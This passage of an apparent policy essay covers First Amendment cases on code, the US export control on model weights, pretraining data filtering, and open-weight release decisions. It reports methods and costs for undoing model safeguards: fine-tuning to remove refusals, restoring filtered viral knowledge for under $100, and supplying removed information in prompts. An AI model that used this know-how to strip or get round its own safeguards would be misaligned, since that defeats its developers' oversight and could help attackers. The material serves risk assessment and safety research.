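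Both rulings depend on specialists being able to understand the code. The *Bernstein* court relied on the fact that cryptographers were using the code to communicate, while the *Junger* court found it enough that programmers could. Neither court required the people who download a program to understand it. Under *Junger*, the source code of an exploit would be speech even if nearly everyone who downloaded it were an unskilled attacker who never looked at it.

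### Programs that bypass the user's mind

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Eric Corley had posted its source code and object code online, and film studios sued him under a law against distributing tools that defeat copy protection.

The court, the Second Circuit, had decided a related case a year earlier about a program that generated buy and sell signals for currency traders. Its sellers claimed that the signals were speech. The court disagreed because the traders, though able to understand the signals, were meant to act on them "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient".

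In *Corley*, the court distinguished between a programmer's possible audiences. Instructions to a computer are never speech. A program's messages to its user may be speech, depending on whether they engage the user's mind. Code that one programmer shows another, including object code, is speech if it conveys information a person can understand.

DeCSS was therefore partly speech, but the court still upheld an order against posting it. The law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, which the judges compared to a skeleton key, and applied whether or not anyone could learn from the code. The judges also noted that anyone in the world could download the program instantly and pass it on. Nobody had suggested a milder restriction that would prevent this.

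Corley's side argued that code is like a blueprint or a recipe, since nothing happens until a person acts on it. The court replied that the "momentary intercession of human action" needed to start a program doesn't make the program pure speech.

Courts have come closest here to the idea of a comprehension step. A builder has to understand a blueprint, while someone with DeCSS only has to start the program. But this distinction doesn't put a general model's weights in a single category, because the answer depends on how the model is used. Typing a request for a sexual image takes about as little time as inserting a disk, while acting on a model's laboratory advice, as the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues tried to do, takes far more thought.

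### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who aren't licensed gun manufacturers. The law covers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or part of one. Defense Distributed and a gun rights organization sued.

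On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against them. It agreed with the older cases that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that judges can't assume it does. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restriction affects a use of the code that communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose, use or intent.

The judges rejected the comparison with a musical score because playing music always expresses something, whereas a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. They gave the example of ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A law against distributing it doesn't automatically violate its programmers' freedom of expression.

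Defense Distributed also argued that its files were protected simply because they were information. The Third Circuit disagreed, citing an earlier case that contrasted a book about mushrooms with aeronautical charts. That court treated the charts as products because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass, even though the charts convey information. Something can therefore be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense without legally being speech.

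The Third Circuit never decided whether the gun files were speech. The complaint listed many file formats without explaining which files could program a printer or what they communicated. Some of the files, such as notes about federal gun laws, weren't even covered by the New Jersey law. The trial court had invited the company to add details, but the company declined, so the case was dismissed. The Third Circuit gave later courts a test but didn't show how it would apply to a file that is both a design and a set of instructions for a machine.

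### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in an order dated April 10, according to Knapp (*Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case and adopt the approach from *Junger*, under which a program's function matters only after a court has accepted the program as speech (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). It also asked the justices to settle whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

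The U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The Court requested a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. As of December 2, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

According to the petition, a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test two weeks after the decision and denied temporary relief in a similar dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes some good news for technology companies, since the judges accepted that code can be speech if it is expressive enough.

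Defense Distributed's main factual claim is that its files "do not self-execute". To make a gun, a person also needs other software, a printer, materials and some judgment. Weights don't run by themselves either. But if *Corley* is right, the need for extra equipment matters less than how much thought the user must contribute.

### Rozenshtein's argument about weights

None of these cases involved model weights. The copyright rulings in London and Munich did, but those courts decided whether a model contained copies of other people's works, not whether releasing it was speech.

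Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the distribution of weights isn't generally protected. He says people use source code partly to explain ideas to one another, but mostly use weights to make a machine perform inference. In his example of a toy model, anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code, while even an expert can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analyzing it with other software. On this view, weights resemble object code more than source code.

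Rozenshtein uses the legal scholar Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger* to answer the possible reply that releasing weights is the best way to show others how a model works. Kerr imagines a person who has designed a new padlock and can best explain it by giving someone a padlock to take apart. By the reasoning in *Junger*, the padlock would then be speech, and so would everything else, because every object is a good means of conveying information about itself. Kerr adds that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, an example the Third Circuit borrowed in 2026.

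Weights could also be protected as scientific data, since they are in a sense a compressed version of their training data and are no less readable than the raw output of a DNA sequencer. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world.

He allows for exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, just as the government couldn't ban a video game by banning its object code. But most people use models through online services and never need the weights. Someone might also release weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would cover the protest, but the government could still restrict the release for an important reason unrelated to the message.

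Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes weights. The article defends SB 1047, a California bill on advanced-model safety that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have made it hard to release a model's weights unless the developer could reasonably exclude certain extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The article argues that the bill would restrict weights because of what they do, as the law in *Corley* restricted DeCSS. It describes general AI systems as tools for expression, which get some protection, but less than speech itself.

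### How the Third Circuit's test might apply

The Third Circuit listed five factors for judges to consider. The table applies them to two imagined releases, a general-use chatbot and a small model that a researcher shares so that colleagues can check a claim about its neurons.

| Factor | Chatbot | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature of the file | Numbers that people can't read directly | Similar numbers, which researchers examine with special software |
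| How people use it | They run it to get answers | They study individual neurons or remove them |
| Who communicates with whom | The file mostly goes from a developer to an inference program | One researcher shows something to another |
| Purpose | To perform tasks | To support or test a claim |
| What it communicates | Little, apart from how the model works | Evidence for the claim |

The research model has a much better claim to protection, even though the two files could be technically identical. The test would therefore not put all weights in one legal category.

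The case for protection could also grow stronger over time. Rozenshtein thinks people will probably never read weights the way characters in *The Matrix* read code. But if Cammarata is right that most neurons serve one main function, researchers may come to use weights much as Bernstein's colleagues used source code. Most people who download a model would still only run it, and the Third Circuit looks at the particular use that a law restricts.

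### Arguments for protecting weights

In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and Mozilla led a joint comment to NTIA, which other civil society organizations and prominent academics also signed. Rozenshtein reports that the signatories warned that courts might find that export controls on weights implicate the First Amendment and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), filed in the same consultation, argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publishing or using open models.

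The warning about scientific dialogue applies more strongly to people who study models than to the much larger number who download a file to run it, and a narrowly written rule could exempt research.

Other writers base their arguments on a model's answers instead of its weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court discussed social media companies' decisions about what to show their users. Soon after that ruling, Paradis (2024) wrote that laws aimed at AI models raise urgent First Amendment questions, at least for language models.

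This argument avoids the problem that nobody can read weights. The developer knows what it wanted the model to be like and the user understands the answer, so the two can communicate through a file neither can read. Defense Distributed's petition makes a similar point by citing Justice Amy Coney Barrett's remark in *Moody* that an algorithm may simply carry out a choice people have made.

The argument works best for traits that a developer deliberately chose, such as a chatbot's tone or its treatment of political questions, and poorly for many dangerous abilities. Anthropic didn't specifically train Claude Mythos Preview to write browser exploits, so that ability is hard to see as a message from Anthropic. The right to receive information doesn't depend on the developer's intentions, but people can exercise much of it through an online service without having the weights.

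### The export control on weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department created an export control for model weights as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The entry, numbered 4E091, covers numerical parameters, including weights, of AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Companies would have needed a license to export them.

The department classified weights as technology rather than software. The 4 in the number stands for computers and the E for technology, whereas software has the letter D. The export regulations define software as programs, which are sequences of instructions for a computer, and technology as information that people need to develop, produce or use something, such as a blueprint or a manual.

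Neither category fits weights well. They contain no sequence of instructions, so they aren't a program in the usual sense, but nobody learns how to make anything by reading them. Commerce classified them as technology, which groups them with blueprints, much as people do when they call weights a data hazard. Rozenshtein groups them with object code, which is closer to how people use the file, although the export rule didn't need a perfect label to work.

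The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, about 16 times the number needed to train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens.

This test treats the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of what it can do. It doesn't depend on comprehension or measure danger directly. Nobody can get below the threshold by rounding the weights, but officials can't determine the amount of computation from the file, so they need the developer's records. A small model fine-tuned for a dangerous purpose could also stay far below the threshold.

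A company needed a license to send secret weights to a customer abroad, but the export control no longer applied once the company published them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to guarding a factory while its blueprints are online.

The exemption makes sense for files that are already public, because a license can't bring back downloaded copies. It makes less sense for first releases, because the developer can still keep the file from spreading by not publishing it. *The Open Weight Paradox* partly blames the constitutional protection of code, but if Rozenshtein is right, that obstacle is smaller for weights than for source code. The exemption did spare Commerce the court case that the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla had warned about.

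The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this announcement was itself a rule, so the department should have submitted it to Congress. The control on weights was still in the Code of Federal Regulations at that point.

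## Removing dangerous content from weights and testing what remains

Developers can't cut a dangerous ability out of a weight file the way an author can delete a worrying paragraph from a paper, because nobody can find the numbers behind that ability and remove only those. They can instead leave out some other part of the release, keep dangerous material out of the training data, or train the finished model to refuse. People who hold the weights can get around all of these measures, so the value of each measure depends on how much effort that takes.

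### Leaving out a component

Microsoft's researchers released DialoGPT without the code that produces text. Leaving it out couldn't separate people who wanted to study the model's answers from people who wanted offensive text, because both groups needed the code. Shevlane concedes that people determined enough to look for a replacement might be more responsible on average, but he considers withholding the code a very imprecise way to control what people do with a model.

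Leaving a step out of a paper works better than leaving a program out of a model release, because a reader has to understand the method to fill the gap. A DialoGPT user only had to find a text-generation program online, which was easy because language models generate text in much the same way. Only the weights are hard for outsiders to replace, but a developer who withholds them hasn't released the model.

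Shevlane also describes two ways to stop people from using a language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis. Vetting leaves the model's abilities intact for everyone else, but it only works while the developer keeps the weights private. Once they are public, only changes to the model itself work.

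### Filtering the training data of a language model

Pretraining data filtering means leaving hazardous material out of the data that a developer first trains a model on. The main alternative is to train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests or to suppress what it knows about a subject. Researchers compare such safeguards by their tamper resistance, or how costly it is for someone who holds the weights to undo them. Safeguards added after pretraining usually do badly, because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can remove them. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)

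The most detailed test on language models is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered data. The models were otherwise identical, so any differences between them came from the filter.

The filter searched every document for terms typical of texts on dangerous biology. In the main stage of training, it flagged about 8 percent of the documents, and the researchers removed them all. For a shorter final stage, they made two versions of the data. The first left out every flagged document, about 9 percent of the total. For the second, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones, so only about 5 percent of the total was removed. Even with this check, filtering took less than one percent of the computing power used for training.

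O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned by asking about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. In one version of the test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, although EleutherAI, one of the organizations involved, reported in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that general-knowledge scores were slightly lower with the stricter filter.

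To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subjects. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still showed noticeably less knowledge of those subjects than the unfiltered model. A model with a leading safeguard added after pretraining returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training.

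Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, overstated the filter's durability when he said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a fine-tuning run like the one in the experiment costs about $50 in computing, and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. The true cost may be somewhat higher, since the models hadn't fully caught up by the end of the run. But O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that someone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money.

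An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Filtering changes the weights, but the user can still put the missing information into the request. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Agent software with a search tool could find such text automatically. O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with a safeguard added after pretraining. This helped, but none of the defenses they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

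O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as scientific facts, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering can produce a fairly durable safeguard when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes a tendency or a niche topic.

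### Filtering viral proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Biologists use these models for tasks such as estimating whether a mutation will damage a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and because the models are much smaller than leading language models, modifying them takes little compute.

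Maiwald and colleagues trained models of this kind in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their widest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, about 4.8 percent of the entries in the training data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11 percent.

The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and almost the same on other proteins. At 3 billion weights, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 across 31 viral tests, with practically no change across 186 non-viral ones. The gap on viral proteins was wider in larger models. Going from 8 million to 3 billion weights, a filtered model gained 99 percent of the unfiltered model's improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36 percent on viral ones.

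In one comparison at the largest size, about 78 percent of the loss came from retroviruses, the family the unfiltered model handled best. A filter can only remove an ability the model would otherwise have had, which is probably why the filter made little difference for some other families.

Fine-tuning on proteins from the removed families restored nearly all of the lost performance at every size. The table gives the cost of restoring the ability to predict hidden amino acids, at the researchers' price of $4 per processor-hour. This was the more expensive of the two abilities whose recovery they measured.

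| Weights in the model | Computing cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Each model had trained on about 315 billion tokens. Training the largest one took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, by the approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND*. Recovery took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹, or about 0.4 percent as many.

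These prices leave out the work of finding and preparing the sequences, although most of them are public. The tests measure general skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm, and nobody has yet worked out how the two are related. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain, but recovery was cheap every time.

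Evo 2, a genomic model whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, has a similar weakness. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that less than one processor-hour of further training could restore knowledge of a missing viral species, even when the new data covered only related species. Recovery was much harder with more distant relatives, and one of two such tests showed no significant improvement. A filter therefore also has to cover a dangerous virus's close relatives, but even a wide filter doesn't stop someone who has the removed data from training the model on it.

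Maiwald and colleagues write that their main finding, that the filter is easy to undo, could itself be an information hazard. They published it to show that open-weight models need other safeguards, but they withheld the weights, the removed data and the fine-tuning code so that readers would not get ready-made files for undoing the filter.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than virology because it relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. In October 2026, Moonshot tried such filtering on one of the most capable open-weight models.

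According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the simulated environments where the model practiced tasks, but kept general coding. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to hacking skills solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 percent, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.2-point improvement, or about one sixth.

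Most of the improvement survived. This would be expected if skill at exploiting flaws comes largely from general programming skill, as it seems to have in Claude Mythos Preview.

The cuts still brought K3.1 Pro's score below that of an open model people could already get, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test. By this measure, Moonshot met its aim, even though it released a model more than twice as successful at exploiting flaws as its predecessor.

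Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so this was not a clean test of pretraining data filtering. If the base had already learned about hacking from K3's original data, the cuts came too late, and a model filtered from the beginning might have lost more. The scores also don't show how much of the skill an outsider could restore by fine-tuning. Public exploit code is plentiful, so training data would probably be easy to find.

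### Testing what someone could make of the weights

Developers used to estimate the risk of an open-weight model mainly by checking how often it refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the version the developer releases, which attackers can fine-tune. In their tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, but it scored higher than human experts after the researchers fine-tuned it.

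Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before the company released it in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

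The fine-tuned gpt-oss was still generally weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. The two were about equal in outside tests by SecureBio. gpt-oss remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

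OpenAI also wanted to know the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version usually matched the other open-weight models or scored slightly higher. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

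The comparison probably overstates how far ahead gpt-oss was, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the rival models. But OpenAI's team used the best methods it had in 2025, so the comparison doesn't show what people will be able to do with the same weights later.

The tests also showed that a partial filter may do very little. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources before training gpt-oss. Its closed model o4-mini had similar general abilities and no such reduction, but it did no better on biology after the researchers trained both models to stop refusing. A model can still learn a fact from half as many documents, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the relevant ones.

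OpenAI was right to assume that people would modify the model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions without its safeguards appeared after the release. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models with similar abilities within weeks but presented no comparable tests.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes worst-case testing a general rule for open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, wrote the framework with the Chinese model developer Z.AI. Under the framework, developers should assess what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by fine-tuning, rather than how the released version behaves.

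This applies even when the main worry is people with little skill. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups with as much money and expertise as a model developer. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users then only have to download it. The abuse-image models the IWF found on the dark web spread in the same way. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with safeguards and one without them grows with model size, so testing only the released version becomes more misleading as models get larger.

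Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or withdraw the model. They sort models into three zones: green for full release, yellow for restricted or gradual release, and red for no release until the developer has reassessed the risk. They give no numbers for how much lower the limit should be for open-weight models, so two developers could follow the framework and reach different decisions about the same model.

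### What filtering still achieves

Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defenses available because "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". A user can still teach the model that capability, as the protein models show, but they have to find the missing knowledge and train the model on it. This is harder than removing refusals, which only requires getting the model to output what it has already learned.

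For language models, the data may cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Someone would then again need to understand the subject well enough to know which documents are worth collecting. However, only one person or group has to do this, and they can then share the new weights with people who know nothing about the subject.

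EleutherAI therefore distinguishes tamper resistance from tamper robustness. It expects filtering to slow down people with little data, but not to withstand unlimited training on good data. For viral proteins, where most of the data are public, filtering offers little protection unless someone also restricts access to the data, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for new measurements. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for combining filtering with access restrictions, since their models needed training data from a viral family to perform well on it, and data from other families didn't help much.

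Filtering also prevents people from restoring a dangerous ability by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary text unrelated to biology, the safeguards added after pretraining quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subjects did not increase. This matters for open-weight models because many people fine-tune them for harmless purposes.

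It may work even better for larger models, since the larger protein models took more computing to restore. But nobody knows whether that trend continues up to the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, more than 900 times as many as the largest protein model in the experiment.

Filtered models still use information in the prompt, and companies that keep their weights private can even benefit from this. EleutherAI suggests that these companies could train a model without the dangerous material and connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users.

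## How release decisions differ from publication decisions

People who have a model's weights can undo most of its safeguards, so the developer's decision whether to release the weights matters a great deal. AI developers first argued at length about such decisions in 2019, and both sides took much of their reasoning from computer security.

### GPT-2 and responsible disclosure

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news articles. Shevlane and Dafoe report that OpenAI shared smaller versions first and planned to release the rest in stages, which it called "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

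In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public, so that the maker has time to write a patch. GPT-2 didn't expose a flaw that one company could repair, so it was less clear what anyone would do with the months gained by delaying its release.

Critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 also drew on computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to the delay because he didn't think such models were dangerous. When his own team released a similar model, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they were a reason for more openness, since defenders need access to the tools. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown students who replicated GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

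The students' success says little about models that cost millions of dollars to train, because GPT-2 was small.

Shevlane later described GPT-2 as a case of selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes some information and withholds the rest. He considered model size a very imprecise way to control how a model is used. The smaller versions wrote less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else.

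Researchers still sometimes apply publication rules to files that people can run. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to pose as attackers and seek a language model's help in obtaining a dangerous virus. Under the paper's "information hazard policy", they left out the detailed chat transcripts and considered requests for more of them case by case. But the model was Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, and other developers had already published a version without its safeguards.

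Withholding the transcripts still made sense, because they showed which questions had produced useful answers, and readers of the paper would not have had to find those questions themselves. But the policy protected only the text. Someone who wanted similar answers could download the model and ask for them, although none of the participants got a complete plan in the one to three hours they had.

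### Counting the people a release adds

A simple way to compare a paper with a weight file is to count added actors, meaning the people who could cause a particular harm with the release minus those who could cause it without the release:

*A* = *N*(with) − *N*(without)

Suppose 100,000 people (an invented number) want to cause some harm that takes only a computer and a suitable model.

| What these people can do | People | What they need from the developer | Total able to cause the harm | Added actors |
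|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent the method and pay for a training run | 10 | Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Write the program from a paper and pay for a training run | 40 | The paper | 50 | 40 |
| Use someone else's training code and pay for a training run | 150 | The paper and code | 200 | 190 |
| Run a finished model but not pay to train one | 19,800 | The weights | 20,000 | 19,990 |
| None of these | 80,000 | More than any of these | 20,000 | 19,990 |

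The paper adds 40 people to those already able, the code adds another 150, and the weights add 19,800 more. Releasing the weights alone would add everyone in the first four rows who wasn't already able.

The order of release matters too. Once the weights are public, releasing the code doesn't increase the number of people who can cause this particular harm, although it might help someone train a better model later. If another developer has published equally capable weights, 20,000 people can already cause the harm, and releasing both the weights and the code doesn't increase that number.

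The effect of publication on each person is *U* − *D*. Adding this up across people gives the expected number of added actors, which follows from the Goldilocks zone.

The count gives a bored teenager and a well-funded group equal weight. It omits people who could already cause the harm but can now do so faster or more often, as well as defenders, whom a release may also help.

One common argument for publishing is that hostile governments could build the model themselves. In the table, these governments would be among the ten people in the first row. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should consider everyone who might misuse a technology, not only the most capable.

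### The cost of replication

Whether attackers would get a large model anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, depends mostly on the cost of a training run.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) estimate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Gopal and colleagues estimate that training the largest of these models alone cost $3 million to $6 million, and note that renting so many processors at once is also difficult. Fine-tuning that model to remove its safeguards cost $200, 15,000 to 30,000 times less.

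Readers of a paper don't have to repeat the research that led to the method, but each of them still has to pay for a training run, which may fail. With the weight file, they can skip both the research and the training. Training gets cheaper as processors and methods improve, so withholding the weights delays other people rather than stopping them for good.

Attackers may also get a tool from one another. If one of the ten people in the first row of the table trained the model and posted it online, all 20,000 would have it.

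Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, in 2023, as an example of how hard it is to enforce restrictions on who may have a model's weights. This difficulty is an argument against relying on secrecy or limited releases.

### Readers, users and defenders

The other factor on the attackers' side is absorption and application capacity, their ability to take in what is released and use it. Its first part, receptiveness, matters much less for weights than for papers, because attackers only have to hear that the model exists and find a copy they can run. Sufficiency, or whether the release is enough to cause harm, depends on the type of harm. A model can generate sexual imagery by itself, but biological harm also requires laboratory work.

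Transferability hardly applies to a general model, because attackers don't have to adapt defensive knowledge for offensive use. A model that finds software flaws for people who want to repair them will find the same flaws for attackers.

Defenders benefit less from a release if they could have obtained the model anyway, so counterfactual possession matters for them too. Large technology companies could often build a similar model themselves, and Shevlane and Dafoe think they would be the most likely to make the relevant discoveries independently. A hospital or a volunteer software project couldn't build one, so releasing weights helps small defenders far more than large ones.

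Publishing weights can also bring more people to work on solutions, but a good solution may not exist. In 2019, some people hoped that programs would learn to detect machine-written text. The team that built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, tested this by discarding the articles that their detector caught. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the team then trained the detector on many of them. An attacker who has both the model and the detector can filter articles the same way before sending any out.

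Developers who host a model can label its output, for instance with a hidden watermark. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run the weights themselves can leave the label out, or remove it by fine-tuning if it is built into the model.

The largest difference is in how fixes spread. Users have a reason to install a software patch because it protects them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but attackers would have to install it, and they have every reason to keep the old one. Tse and colleagues note that even well-meaning companies that build on the model may not update it.

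### Why a release cannot be recalled

A website can stop offering a weight file, but Kapoor and colleagues note that users can keep sharing it directly with each other. Licence terms don't solve the problem either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, a use Meta's licence prohibited.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare weights to a manual for making biological weapons, which would be "irreversibly proliferated" once public. They argue that publicly releasing weights that could help people make such weapons could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists would be more likely to use them. They propose an international agreement against releasing any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

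*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem, since a release in one country affects all the others. One of its research priorities is finding ways to trace harmful models to their origin.

Published papers, like released weights, can't be recalled, because retracting a paper doesn't make its readers forget it. But a developer, unlike a paper's author, can host the model and let people use it while finding out more, and still release the weights later. As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can open a closed model but can't undo that decision.

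An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that releasing a model would do 10 units of good a year and a 10 percent chance that it would do 50 units of harm a year. Over ten years, the expected value of releasing it now is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

Now suppose that the developer keeps the weights private for a year, during which nobody benefits, and learns which case it is in. It then releases the model only if this would do good, which leaves nine years of benefit:

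0.9 × 90 = 81.

Waiting is worth about twice as much as releasing immediately, even though it gives up a year of benefits. If the developer could recall the weights after a year of harm, releasing them immediately would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, and waiting would be worth slightly less. The case for waiting therefore depends entirely on the release being permanent.

It also depends on learning something during the year, which may not happen. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer could wait a year, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the system is safe.

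Gopal and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a model's weights, or fails to protect them from theft, should be liable for catastrophic damage that the model later helps to cause, no matter who causes it. Developers would have to carry insurance, much as the owners of nuclear power plants do, and insurers would charge more for models with dangerous abilities.

### Changes after release

The risk from a weight file depends on what other people build later. Shevlane mentions complementary technologies as one reason a release's effects are hard to forecast. Better agent software can let the same weights carry out longer tasks, and cheaper hardware can let more people run a large model.

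In the example above, someone could publish an application that installs and runs the model with one click. If 30,000 of the 80,000 people in the last row can use it, the number of added actors rises from 19,990 to 49,990, although the developer has released nothing new.

A paper can also become more dangerous as equipment improves, which happened with the published genome of the 1918 influenza virus. But someone usually has to work out how to use the paper's information with the new equipment, while a person with an old weight file may only need to install a new program.

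The risk from a released model can also fall over time. If defenders use the model to find and repair flaws in common software, attackers who run the same model will find less to exploit. Newer releases can also make an old one irrelevant. Hardly anyone who wanted to write fake news today would choose GPT-2.

A developer's tests at the time of release can't show how much harm a released file will do. Neither can comparisons with other models, which now play a large part in release decisions.

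### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that people who warned about open-weight models often described what someone could do with a model without asking what they could already do without it. A model might explain something dangerous that was also on Wikipedia, for example. Their framework for estimating marginal risk has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
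2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
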